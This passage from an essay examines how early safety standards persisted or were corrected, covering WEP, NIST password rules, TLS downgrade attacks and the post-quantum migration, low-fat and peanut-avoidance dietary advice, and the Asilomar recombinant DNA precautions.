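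Companies would quite possibly have been better off without WEP. Borisov and colleagues advised them to treat the wireless network like the open internet and have staff connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel that many already used when dialling in from outside. The need for a VPN would have been obvious if the Wi-Fi standard had included no encryption. WEP obscured that need, and so did marketing, with one manufacturer advertising 64-bit strength when 24 of those bits were public. This looks like crowding out, though nobody knows how many companies would have set up a VPN if WEP hadn't existed.

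For most households, though, the realistic alternative to WEP's weak encryption was no encryption. In 2004 volunteers drove around with laptops and logged about 228,000 access points. Over 60 percent had no encryption switched on, even though WEP was built in, and few of their owners would have set up a VPN instead. WEP at least kept out neighbours who made little effort to get in.

### Password rules without any hardware behind them

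Bad password rules lasted even though a website's owner can usually change them in an afternoon. In 2004 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the American government, published a guideline on electronic authentication. In an appendix, Bill Burr, a NIST manager, scored passwords by their entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker should need.

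Burr had no large collection of real passwords, so he adapted estimates of how predictable English text is. The first character counted for 4 bits, the next seven for 2 bits each, and the ninth to twentieth for 1.5 bits each. A composition rule requiring capitals and non-letter characters added 6 bits. Checking passwords against a large dictionary added up to 6 more.

| Password chosen by the user | Score in bits |
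|---|---|
| 8 characters, no rules | 18 |
| 8 characters, composition rule | 24 |
| 8 characters, composition rule and dictionary check | 30 |
| 12 characters, no rules | 24 |
| 15 characters, no rules | 28.5 |

Burr calculated in the same appendix that four more characters would add as much strength to a password as the composition rule, and that a good dictionary check would too. Many organisations still chose the composition rule, perhaps because many older Unix systems ignored everything after the eighth character, so longer passwords would not have helped.

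NIST's 6 bits for composition were a guess about how people would respond to the rules, and most people predictably put a capital at the start and a digit or an exclamation mark at the end. In 2010 Matt Weir and colleagues ran cracking programs on large sets of leaked passwords, including 32 million from the games company RockYou, and found that NIST's scores were a poor guide to how well passwords resisted cracking. A year later Saranga Komanduri and colleagues asked 5,000 people online to create passwords under different rules. A plain 16-character minimum produced less predictable passwords than an eight-character minimum with a strict composition rule, and on many measures it was easier to use.

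Forced password changes did even worse. Organisations make passwords expire so that a thief who has one will soon be locked out, but this often failed because the new password was easy to guess from the old one. In 2010, Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter studied records from more than 7,700 old university accounts whose holders had to change their password every three months. They wrote a program that started from a known old password and tried the changes people tend to make, such as raising a number by one. For 17 percent of the accounts, it found the next password in fewer than five guesses, few enough to try on a live login page. With a stolen file of scrambled passwords, it broke 41 percent of the new passwords within about three seconds each.

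Burr told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he regretted much of what he had done. He had asked to study real passwords on NIST's own network, but its administrators refused on privacy grounds, so he relied on a paper from the mid-1980s. His use of such an old source explains the error. It also weakens the case that NIST's guidance was influential, because the US Department of Defense had already told its computer centres in 1985 to give passwords a maximum life of a year. NIST gave an existing practice more authority, and offices with no knowledge of cryptography could then cite a federal document for it.

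In June 2017 NIST reversed its own advice, saying that sites "should not" impose composition rules or routine expiry. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) changed this to "shall not". Sites must instead check passwords against a list of common, expected or stolen ones, and require at least 15 characters where the password is the only protection. They must still force a change when there is evidence of theft. The rules are for federal systems, and private companies may ignore them.

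Many websites ignored NIST's 2017 advice. In 2022, Kevin Lee, Sten Sjöberg and Arvind Narayanan examined 120 of the most popular English-language websites and found that 45 percent still required particular character types, while 75 percent failed to block the most common passwords. Only 13 percent followed all the relevant good practices. In 2023, Suood Alroomi and Frank Li automatically checked more than 20,000 sites and found that over half accepted passwords of six characters or fewer. Those sites had never met even NIST's old standard, so they weren't stuck with it. Both surveys predate the outright ban, so they can't show whether it has changed anything.

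An informational cascade would explain why organisations adopted the rules, but good public evidence should have ended it, as it did among specialists. Two other causes seem more important in explaining why the rules persisted. First, some firms answer to bodies other than NIST. The payment card industry, whose deadline did a lot to end WEP in shops, published version 4 of its security rules in 2022 and required passwords to contain both letters and digits. It also kept the 90-day change where a password is the only safeguard, unless the system assesses each login's risk automatically. Second, the people who set the rules feel little of the annoyance they cause when users can't take their business elsewhere, as with a university system. In 2010 Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley compared 75 websites and found the strictest policies at universities and government agencies, not at the sites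 with the most to lose.

It is hard to say that things would have been better if NIST had given no advice, because organisations would probably have kept copying the 1985 advice. Composition rules also did some good compared with having no rules. Forced expiry was the rule people could most safely have done without, since it was a constant burden and Sonia Chiasson and Paul van Oorschot calculated in 2015 that even its theoretical benefit was minor.

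### TLS and the cost of keeping old options

TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Netscape released its predecessor, SSL, in 1995. The first public version had serious flaws, but a redesigned one replaced it within about two years. These flaws did much less damage than WEP's because SSL ran in software and the web was small.

Its designers had also made the algorithms replaceable. At the start of each connection, the browser lists the combinations of algorithms it supports, called cipher suites, and the server picks one. When an algorithm weakens, developers can add a stronger one and later remove the old one. Browser makers have done this repeatedly, including in 2016, when they dropped RC4, the cipher in WEP.

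The weak point is removing the low-security options. Borisov and colleagues had warned in 2001 that attackers can also use a low-security option that a standard requires everyone to support. They cited a 1996 analysis of SSL by Wagner and Bruce Schneier, which described attackers tricking both ends into using a weaker cipher suite. Two discoveries in 2015 showed how serious the problem was.

In the 1990s American law limited the encryption that companies could export, so SSL and early TLS included "export-grade" suites with 512-bit public keys. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but when researchers announced the FREAK attack in March 2015, more than a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export suites. In the attack, someone between the browser and the server changes the browser's request for ordinary RSA encryption into a request for the export version.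 The server answers with a 512-bit key. The browser should reject this key because it didn't request one, but a bug made several major browsers accept it. The attacker then factors the key, which at the time cost about $100 in rented computing.

Logjam, published two months later by David Adrian and colleagues, needed no bug in the browser. It attacks Diffie–Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key, which relies on a large prime number. In TLS up to version 1.2, the server signs its key-exchange values but not the choice of cipher suite. An attacker can therefore pose as the browser and request the export suite, and the browser receives a weak 512-bit prime with a valid signature. After a week of preparation for one prime, the researchers could break a connection that used it in about a minute. Of the servers that supported the export suite, 82 percent shared a single prime.

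These leftovers did harm, but most of them weren't locked in. Turning off an export suite is a small change to a server's settings, and browser makers soon began refusing short keys. The suites had stayed on because they seemed harmless and nobody was responsible for checking. Neglect looks like lock-in from the outside, but the two can be told apart by how quickly people drop the old option once someone draws attention to it.

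The export suites also show that a weak standard helps people who would otherwise have nothing, but can hurt everyone else if it stays available inside a strong one. A foreign user in 1996 who couldn't legally get strong encryption from an American supplier was only slightly better off with 40-bit ciphers than with nothing, since one student with 120 workstations had already broken Netscape's export encryption in August 1995. Twenty years later, the same option was still available and endangered people who had strong encryption.

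### TLS 1.3 in disguise

TLS ran into a less forgiving kind of lock-in with version 1.3, which its designers finished in 2018. A browser used to open a connection by stating the highest version it supported, and a server that didn't support that version was supposed to reply with the highest one it did. This mechanism was meant to let new versions of TLS replace old ones. But some servers closed the connection when they received an unfamiliar version number, and so did some "middleboxes", the firewalls and filters that companies and schools put between their users and the internet. Their makers had tested them with the versions in use at the time, and the failure hadn't mattered for years because no new version had come out.

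When browser makers tested drafts of TLS 1.3, too many connections failed. A browser that breaks websites loses users, so none of them could switch and wait for the equipment to be updated. Instead, the designers made TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2. The browser's opening message gives the version as 1.2, and the real list of versions is in an extension that old equipment ignores. Both sides can also send a message that no longer does anything, so that the exchange looks like a resumed TLS 1.2 session.

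This case meets the test of cause better than the export suites do, because the designers of TLS 1.3 had a working protocol and equipment built around the old version delayed it. The owners of that equipment weren't parties to the connections it disrupted. The harm was limited to perhaps a year of delay and some permanent clutter in the protocol. Users still got the better version, including signatures that cover the whole negotiation and so stop attacks like Logjam. Browsers now also insert random meaningless values into their opening messages, so that equipment that can't handle new options fails during testing rather than years later.

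### The move to post-quantum cryptography

A much larger replacement is now under way. Browsers and servers agree on keys and prove their identity with public-key cryptography, which is safe only while nobody can solve certain mathematical problems fast enough. A large quantum computer could solve the problems that common systems rely on, so in 2024 NIST published "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that both companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses didn't affect NIST's new standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. Both companies moved their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

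The companies haven't named the algorithms, so it's hard to know which ones people should stop using first. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from a US National Security Agency (NSA) warning three days earlier that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are very common, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, doubts that the warning's wording shows this, since the agency already recommended larger curves and long RSA keys.

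If Valsorda is right, some of the organisations slowest to change their encryption will have been lucky. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin recalls in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA urged people in 2005 to move from RSA, published in 1978, to elliptic curves. In 2015 it told those who hadn't yet moved to save their money for post-quantum algorithms. Long RSA keys remain acceptable for now, so an organisation that ignored the 2005 advice may be safer today than one that followed it with a small curve. An older approach that stays in use isn't always worse than its replacement, and sometimes this becomes clear only after decades.

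It's also uncertain how well the post-quantum standards will hold up. In the same week, Anthropic published a separate theoretical result on lattices, the mathematics behind the main standards. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that these foundations may be weaker than experts expected, but not by enough to stop using the standards. The NSA still plans to use them. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the agency stressed in its advisory that being able to replace an algorithm matters as much as its strength.

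TLS has so far managed the easier half of its move to post-quantum cryptography, which is key exchange. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73 percent of human connections to Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, already agree on keys with a post-quantum method. Browser makers and companies like Cloudflare could arrange much of this between them. But those connections still rely on the old algorithms to prove that the website is genuine. *Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) targeted a million public web addresses and also found that the results for authentication differed from those for key exchange.

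One reason is that post-quantum signatures are much larger than current ones. Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) estimates that roughly 5 percent of connections on real networks would fail if sites simply swapped them in. Cloudflare (2026) and other companies are developing a format in which many certificates share a few large signatures. Cloudflare has moved its deadline for the whole transition from 2029 to 2027, but even when it can issue such certificates, Chrome has to agree to trust them.

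Adding the new certificates isn't enough, just as adding strong cipher suites didn't stop FREAK. Hurst points out that if an attacker can forge certificates under an old root (the master key that browsers use to check other certificates), every browser that still trusts it is exposed, even if it also trusts the replacement. Somebody has to remove the old root, and public bodies have been slow at comparable jobs. The US government told its agencies to secure their internet address records with digital signatures by December 2009, and nearly seventeen years later NIST still finds federal domains without signatures.

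The federal deadline for post-quantum cryptography is now 2030, five years earlier than before. Software can probably meet it, but some equipment may not, because the algorithm that checks its updates is built into the hardware. Hurst suggests that buyers ask vendors how they would change that algorithm. If the vendor would have to replace the circuit board, the buyer will have the same problem as people who bought Wi-Fi cards in 1999.

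## Case histories from dietary advice: low-fat eating and peanut avoidance

Showing that a diet is bad is much harder than showing that a cipher is, because heart disease takes decades to develop and people eat many things that officials never recommended. Even so, researchers eventually ran large randomised trials on two well-known pieces of official advice: that all Americans should eat less fat, and that parents should keep peanuts away from babies at high risk of allergy.

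### How a limit on total fat became official

*Dietary Goals for the United States* (1977), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs, set the first official American numerical target for fat intake. The committee's chairman, George McGovern, presented it as the first comprehensive federal statement on risk factors in the American diet. The report recommended cutting fat from about 40 percent of energy intake to 30 percent, with saturated fat (mostly from meat, butter and milk) at about 10 percent. It also recommended limiting cholesterol to 300 milligrams a day and eating 40 percent less sugar.

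Fat, carbohydrate, protein and alcohol supply all of a person's energy, so if the share from fat falls by ten points, the share from the others has to rise by ten. The committee chose to raise carbohydrate, with a goal of 55 to 60 percent. Sugar was to fall to 15 percent, which left 40 to 45 percent for grains, fruit and vegetables. By McGovern's figures, these foods supplied only a little over 20 percent at the time, so the committee was also advising people to eat about twice as much of them.

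Mark Hegsted, a Harvard nutritionist who had advised the committee's staff, expected critics to say that nobody had proved the benefits. He answered that nobody had planned the existing diet, and that the question was "not why should we change our diet but why not". He thought that eating less fat, sugar and salt carried no identifiable risks. This is a sensible argument for a precaution with few downsides, but only if someone has checked what people will eat instead.

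Industry groups and some scientists objected that the evidence didn't support such exact numbers. The federal health and agriculture departments (HHS and USDA) then brought in outside scientists, according to their *History of the Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. In 1980 the departments published the first Dietary Guidelines, which had no numbers for fat. The numbers came back in 1990, the year Congress required a new edition every five years.

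| Document | Total fat, share of energy | Saturated fat |
|---|---|---|
| Dietary Goals, 1977 | about 30 percent | about 10 percent |
| Guidelines, 1980 and 1985 | "avoid too much" | "avoid too much" |
| Guidelines, 1990 to 2000 | 30 percent or less | less than 10 percent |
| Guidelines, 2005 and 2010 | 20 to 35 percent | less than 10 percent |
| Guidelines, 2015 and 2020 | no separate limit | less than 10 percent |
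| Guidelines, 2025–2030 | no number | no more than 10 percent |

Far more people saw the food pyramid, which USDA released in 1992, than read the guidelines. In *The Food Guide Pyramid* (1996), a booklet for the public, the base is 6 to 11 daily servings of bread, cereal, rice and pasta. Fats, oils and sweets share the tip, to be used sparingly, so olive oil is in the same place as lard. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, told readers of a consumer guide that reducing fat had "the highest priority" because the evidence for it was strongest.

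### Testing the limit on total fat

Critics of this advice often treat three claims as one: that limiting total fat was a mistake, that limiting saturated fat was a mistake, and that the advice made Americans fat. The evidence is much better for the claim about total fat than for the other two.

The largest test was part of the Women's Health Initiative, a US government research programme on older women's health. Between 1993 and 1998, researchers recruited 48,835 women aged 50 to 79 and randomly assigned 40 percent of them to a low-fat diet. These women aimed to get 20 percent of their energy from fat and to eat more fruit, vegetables and grains. They attended 18 group sessions in the first year and one every three months after that. The researchers did not ask them to lose weight. The other 60 percent received a copy of the official dietary guidelines and no coaching.

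Howard, Van Horn and colleagues (2006) reported in *Low-Fat Dietary Pattern and Risk of Cardiovascular Disease* that, after an average of 8.1 years, the diet had made almost no difference to the women's risk of heart disease or stroke. The rate of coronary heart disease was 3 percent lower in the diet group and the rate of stroke 2 percent higher, and chance could easily explain both differences. The diet didn't reduce colorectal cancer either, according to Newswise's *Low Fat Diet Has Little Effect on Reducing Risk of Breast Cancer* (2006). The rate of breast cancer was 8 percent lower in the diet group after a median of 8.5 years, according to *Weight loss, diet composition and breast cancer incidence and outcome*, but this too could have been chance.

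The women missed their target of getting 20 percent of their energy from fat. In the sixth year they reported about 29 percent, compared with 37 percent in the other group. This makes the trial less useful for learning what a very low-fat diet would do, but a better test of the official advice, because 29 percent is almost exactly what the government had asked everyone to aim for. The trial can't show what the same diet would do for men, or for people who started it at age twenty.

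Defenders of low-fat eating point to the later follow-up, in which fewer women in the diet group died after breast cancer. Ligibel (2019), in *Is It Time to Give Breast Cancer Patients a Prescription*, notes a slight imbalance between the groups of patients in this analysis. Randomisation had balanced the women who joined the trial, but it couldn't guarantee balance among those who later developed breast cancer. The finding may be real, but it has little to do with heart disease, which the limit on fat was mainly meant to prevent.

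PREDIMED, a Spanish trial of about 7,400 people at high risk of heart disease, compared advice to eat less fat with a Mediterranean diet that included extra olive oil or nuts. The Mediterranean groups had about 30 percent fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The investigators retracted and republished the results in 2018 because some participants hadn't been properly randomised, but the estimate hardly changed. However, the low-fat group barely reduced its fat intake, so the trial is better evidence for olive oil and nuts than against low-fat eating.

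The limit on total fat was therefore probably a mistake, in that people who met it benefited little or not at all. Judging by the Women's Health Initiative, following it did most of them no serious harm.

### Saturated fat is a different argument

The Women's Health Initiative can't settle whether people should limit saturated fat, because the diet group's intake was only about three percentage points below the other group's. The officials who wrote the 2015 guidelines relied instead on what they called "strong and consistent evidence" linking the replacement of saturated with polyunsaturated fats to fewer heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths (Food Politics, *Key excerpts from the Dietary Guidelines*). In 2020 Lee Hooper and colleagues reviewed 15 randomised trials for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, and found that cutting saturated fat for at least two years reduced cardiovascular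 events by about 17 percent, with little effect on total deaths.

Critics focus on how the advice began. *Dietary Saturated Fats and Health* points out that much of the early case came from the Seven Countries Study, which followed 12,763 men but recorded the diets of fewer than 5 percent of them. An observational study like this couldn't show that saturated fat caused heart disease. That is a fair criticism of how sure some experts were in the 1960s, but it is a much weaker argument against today's limit on saturated fat, because the limit's defenders can now cite trials.

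The newest guidelines are an odd compromise. The National Law Review reports that when HHS and USDA released them on 7 January 2026, the Trump administration had set aside its scientific advisory committee's report. HHS and USDA's *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030* criticises the committee for continuing to recommend low-fat dairy and replacements for butter. Yet their *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030* keeps the 10 percent limit on saturated fat, while listing butter and beef tallow among the options for cooking. It also calls for more high-quality research on which fats are best for long-term health, and now recommends two to four servings of whole grains a day.

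On a 2,000-calorie diet, the 10 percent limit allows about 22 grams of saturated fat a day. Three cups of whole milk and a tablespoon of butter contain about 21 grams, which leaves about 1 gram for steak or anything else. Nutritionists quoted in Stanford Medicine's *2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines* were relieved that the limit had survived but complained that the recommended foods would make it hard to meet. The saturated-fat limit is still official policy almost fifty years after the Dietary Goals, but this isn't evidence of lock-in unless someone shows that dropping it would be better.

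### Did the advice make people fat?

About 15 percent of American adults were obese in the late 1970s, and more than 40 percent were by the late 2010s. *Alternative Dietary Patterns for Americans* attributes the increase partly to official advice that led people to replace fat with carbohydrate. The government's own advisory committee raised this concern in 2000, writing that the low-fat message "could engender an overconsumption of total calories in the form of carbohydrates".

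The timing fits, but what people ate fits less well. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of women's energy that came from fat fell from 36.1 percent in the early 1970s to 32.8 percent in 1999–2000, while their total intake rose from 1,542 to 1,877 calories a day. A gram of fat has about nine calories, so by these figures women's fat intake rose from 62 to 68 grams a day. They also ate a lot more carbohydrate.

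*Food Science Challenge* even says that the public has more or less ignored every edition of the guidelines. People who did follow the advice don't seem to have gained weight. In the Women's Health Initiative, women on the low-fat diet lost about 3 percent of their weight in the first year, and some of this difference remained in the sixth.

A weaker version of the claim may still be true. Food companies sold low-fat biscuits and sweetened yoghurts as healthy, and many customers may have eaten more of them as a result. The low-fat slogan would then have affected people who missed the rest of the official advice, which was to eat less sugar too. This effect is hard to separate from those of cheaper food, bigger portions and other changes in those decades.

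### Margarine and trans fats

The harm from substitution is more certain for trans fats. Manufacturers used to make spreads and shortening by adding hydrogen to vegetable oil, which turns it solid. If they stopped partway, some of the remaining double bonds in the fat changed from a bent shape (cis) to a straighter one (trans). The straighter molecules pack more tightly, so the product behaves like butter even though it contains less saturated fat.

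In 1990 the Dutch researchers Ronald Mensink and Martijn Katan fed 59 healthy volunteers three diets for three weeks each. The diets differed only in the type of fat that supplied a tenth of the energy. Compared with a diet rich in the main fat in olive oil, the trans-fat diet raised LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, almost as much as the saturated-fat diet did. Unlike saturated fat, it also lowered HDL, the protective kind. So people who had replaced butter with a margarine high in trans fats were probably worse off. In 1994 Walter Willett and Alberto Ascherio made a rough estimate that trans fats might be causing more than 30,000 deaths a year in the United States.

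Official advice caused only part of this. Americans were already eating more margarine than butter by the late 1950s, largely because it was cheaper. Health campaigners had a more direct influence in the 1980s, when they pressed restaurants and food companies to stop using beef fat and tropical oils. Many companies switched to partially hydrogenated oils. In 1988, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, one of the leading campaign groups, told its readers that the charges against trans fats didn't stand up. It changed its position as the evidence came in, and in 1994 petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to add trans fats to food labels.

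The labels arrived in 2006, sixteen years after Mensink and Katan's experiment, and the FDA gave most manufacturers until 2018 to stop using partially hydrogenated oils. Denmark had set a strict limit in 2003, so the oils could clearly be replaced. The error looks like one that could have been corrected between 1990 and 2018. But manufacturers' recipes and slow regulators caused much of the delay, along with the earlier advice about butter.

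### Was research on sugar crowded out?

In *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research*, Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz (2016) used internal documents to show how a trade group, the Sugar Research Foundation, began paying for research on heart disease in 1965. Its first project was a literature review by three Harvard nutritionists, including Hegsted, that singled out fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes of heart disease and played down the evidence against sugar. According to Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*, the trade group also examined drafts, and the published review disclosed neither this nor the funding.

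The researchers went further in press interviews, claiming that the review had delayed a consensus on sugar for decades. The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer disagreed and found no "smoking gun", as CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) reports. The Harvard group had just finished a study, funded by the dairy industry, that supported their long-held view that saturated fat mattered most and sugar had little effect. They had therefore reached the sugar industry's preferred conclusion before it hired them, and against the dairy industry's interests. The American Heart Association had also already advised people to limit saturated fat.

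In their reply, *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018) deny having concluded that the review meaningfully shaped science or policy. Their papers therefore show bias in one review, and perhaps a pattern of industry influence, but not that work on fat displaced work on sugar. They also report that the foundation stopped funding a project in the 1970s and never disclosed its preliminary data, which had strengthened the case against sugar. This held back knowledge about sugar, but the foundation would have had the same motive to withhold unfavorable results if nobody had been worried about fat.

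Officials also advised people to eat less sugar. Hegsted himself recommended this when he testified to McGovern's committee in 1976, and the committee asked for a 40 percent cut in sugar but only a 25 percent cut in fat. One of the seven headings in USDA and HHS's *Nutrition and Your Health* (1985) was "Avoid Too Much Sugar".

Fat got more attention than sugar. The government paid for a trial of low-fat eating with almost 49,000 women, and nobody has run a comparable trial on sugar and heart disease. The FDA made manufacturers list total fat on nearly all packaged foods in the 1990s but didn't require a line for added sugars until a 2016 rule. Crowding out would produce this pattern, but so would a belief among most experts that the evidence on fat was better. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would need to find the sugar studies that researchers proposed and funders turned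 down.

### How long the fat limit lasted

The total-fat limit influenced at least labels, recipes and school meals. A realistic alternative was to tell people to change the kind of fat they ate and not worry about the amount. The American Heart Association had emphasised replacing saturated with polyunsaturated fat as early as 1961.

How long the limit on fat persisted depends on which version one looks at. By the late 1990s, there was good evidence that the type of fat mattered more than the amount. In 2005, before the Women's Health Initiative published its results, the guidelines replaced the 30 percent ceiling with a range of 20 to 35 percent. *A healthy approach to dietary fats* describes how the 2015 advisory committee set no upper limit because the evidence didn't support one, though the final guidelines still mentioned the old range in passing. Officials also dropped the numerical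 limit on dietary cholesterol that year. eCampusOntario's *Understanding the Bigger Picture of Dietary Guidelines* explains that cholesterol in food has less effect on blood cholesterol than experts had believed. The change wasn't quick, but the field dropped the 30 percent ceiling within about ten years of the contrary evidence, so that rule was not locked in.

The limit lasted longer in regulations. Since the 1990s the FDA had let companies call a food "healthy" only if it was low in total fat, among other things. Some highly sweetened cereals qualified, but nuts and salmon didn't. The FDA finalised a new definition in December 2024, almost twenty years after the dietary guidelines had dropped the limit. Here the early choice does explain much of the delay, because changing a regulation takes formal proceedings and companies had already designed products and packages around the old definition.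 The law requires a new edition of the guidelines every five years, but nothing comparable forced the FDA to reconsider its definition.

### Keeping peanuts from babies

In the late 1990s, peanut allergy was becoming more common, and doctors didn't know how to prevent it. In 1998, the British health department advised that infants from families with allergic conditions "should avoid peanuts until 3 years", according to *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice for high-risk infants in 2000. Avoidance seemed obviously safe because a child who never eats peanuts can't have an allergic reaction to eating them.

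This reasoning probably failed because babies are exposed to peanut even when they don't eat it. Gideon Lack, who led the later trial, had proposed that peanut dust entering through broken skin leads the immune system to react against peanut, while eating peanut builds tolerance. Babies with eczema have broken skin, and many live in homes where someone eats peanut butter. If Lack is right, parents who followed the advice prevented the protective exposure but not the harmful one.

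Doctors withdrew the advice before anyone had proved this. Studies in which mothers or infants avoided particular foods repeatedly failed to show any benefit, so the American recommendation ended in 2008 and the British one in 2009. Also in 2008, George Du Toit, Lack and colleagues reported that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among children of similar ancestry in Israel. Israeli parents usually started giving their babies peanut snacks at about seven months. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and the comparison couldn't rule them all out as causes.

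### The LEAP trial

The same group had already begun a randomised trial, LEAP (Learning Early about Peanut Allergy), described in *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015). The researchers enrolled 640 babies between four and eleven months old at one British centre, all with severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. They pricked each baby's skin with peanut extract and measured the wheal, the raised bump a sensitive child develops. They excluded 76 babies with wheals larger than four millimetres, who were probably allergic already.

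They divided the rest into those with no wheal and those with a small one, and within each group randomly assigned half to eat peanut and half to avoid it until age five. The children assigned to eat peanut had at least six grams of peanut protein a week, spread over three or more meals. Most had it as Bamba, an Israeli snack made of peanut butter and puffed maize. At age five, nearly all the children ate a measured dose of peanut under supervision, so the result didn't depend on what parents remembered or suspected.

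| Skin test as a baby | Children | Allergic at five, avoided peanut | Allergic at five, ate peanut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wheal | 530 | 13.7 percent | 1.9 percent |
| Wheal of 1 to 4 mm | 98 | 35.3 percent | 10.6 percent |
| All | 628 | 17.2 percent | 3.2 percent |

*Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* gives the combined figures. They differ by 14 percentage points, so one child avoided the allergy for about every seven (1 / 0.14) whose parents were asked to feed them peanut. The peanut group includes the seven babies who reacted to their first dose and never ate peanut again, which lowers the measured benefit.

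Du Toit and colleagues found no significant difference in serious adverse events, though minor ones, such as colds and hives, were slightly more common among the children who ate peanut. The parents knew which group their child was in, because the researchers couldn't afford a placebo version of Bamba. This matters less than usual, since it's hard to see how a parent's expectations could produce or prevent an allergic reaction five years later. *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* summarises a follow-up in which the protection held after the children had gone a year without peanut. Later work found that it lasted into adolescence.

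LEAP is useful here because half of the children grew up under something close to the old advice and half under its opposite. For most early safety efforts, nobody has observed the results of the opposite approach. The match isn't perfect, since the advice was to avoid peanuts until age three and the LEAP avoidance group avoided them until five. The Women's Health Initiative was also randomised, but its researchers had to change whole diets, rely on women's reports of what they ate and wait for diseases with many causes. The LEAP researchers had a far easier job because they studied one food and one allergy, and allergy rates differed sevenfold in the larger skin-test group.

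### What changed after LEAP

Within months of the trial, the *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*, a joint statement by allergy and paediatric organisations, recommended introducing peanut early to high-risk infants. In January 2017 an expert panel sponsored by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases completed the reversal of the old advice. It recommended peanut from four to six months for infants with severe eczema or egg allergy, usually after an allergy test, and from around six months for those with milder eczema.

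Peanut allergy diagnoses have since fallen. *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (Gabryszewski, Dudley et al., 2025) examined the records of American children up to the age of three. Of those who entered the study before LEAP, 0.79 percent were diagnosed with peanut allergy, compared with 0.53 percent of those who entered after the first new guidance in 2015 and 0.45 percent of those who entered after the 2017 guidelines. Overall, the rate fell by 43 percent, or about one fewer diagnosis per 300 children. The study covered about 125,000 children at nearly 50 clinics, according to Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies* (2025).

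These numbers are weaker evidence than LEAP. The researchers identified allergies from medical codes and prescriptions for adrenaline injectors, not from feeding tests, and doctors may have changed how they diagnose allergies. The clinics may also not represent the whole country (HCPLive, 2025). Results from Australia are less encouraging. Victoria Soriano and colleagues gave feeding tests to infants in Melbourne and found that 2.6 percent had a peanut allergy in 2018–19, compared with 3.1 percent about ten years earlier. Far more parents were giving their babies peanut by 2018–19, but chance could explain the difference in allergy rates.

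One reason for a modest effect may be that guidelines aimed mainly at the highest-risk babies miss most future cases. *Defining the window of opportunity and target populations to prevent peanut allergy* combines data from LEAP and a trial in the general population. It estimates that giving peanut early only to babies with severe eczema would prevent less than 5 percent of peanut allergy, compared with about 77 percent if all babies were given it early.

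LEAP is about as strong as evidence could be that a better alternative was available, since early feeding was already normal in Israel when British and American doctors advised against it. The effect of the advice is less certain. Officials gave it because peanut allergy was already rising before 1998, and British parents may have been keeping peanuts from babies anyway. Nobody has a good count of how many children became allergic because of the advice.

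Peanut avoidance is a surprisingly poor example of lock-in, judging by how long the official advice lasted. Doctors dropped it in 2008, after eight to eleven years, because it had no evidence behind it. That was seven years before LEAP showed that it did harm, and most of those years passed while the LEAP children grew to age five. But although doctors had stopped telling parents to wait until a child was three, no new guidance told them to introduce peanuts early until 2015, so a cautious family could easily have gone on avoiding peanuts until then.

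## Case histories from biology: recombinant DNA rules and the word "airborne"

Biologists corrected the first strict rules for genetic engineering after about four years, even faster than doctors dropped the peanut advice. They took far longer to correct the belief that most respiratory infections travel in large droplets that soon fall to the ground. That belief lasted for most of the twentieth century and still shaped official advice when COVID-19 arrived.

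### The Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to cut DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Some worried about what they might make by accident, such as a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments. Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, calls the response remarkably swift, since the technique had appeared only in 1973.

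In February 1975 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether the pause should end. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sorts experiments into four grades, each adding to the precautions of the one before.

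| Grade | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that swap genes naturally |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted entry, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally swap genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria | Copying random pieces of mammal DNA |
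| High | Airlocks, showers, treated waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to a useful antibiotic |

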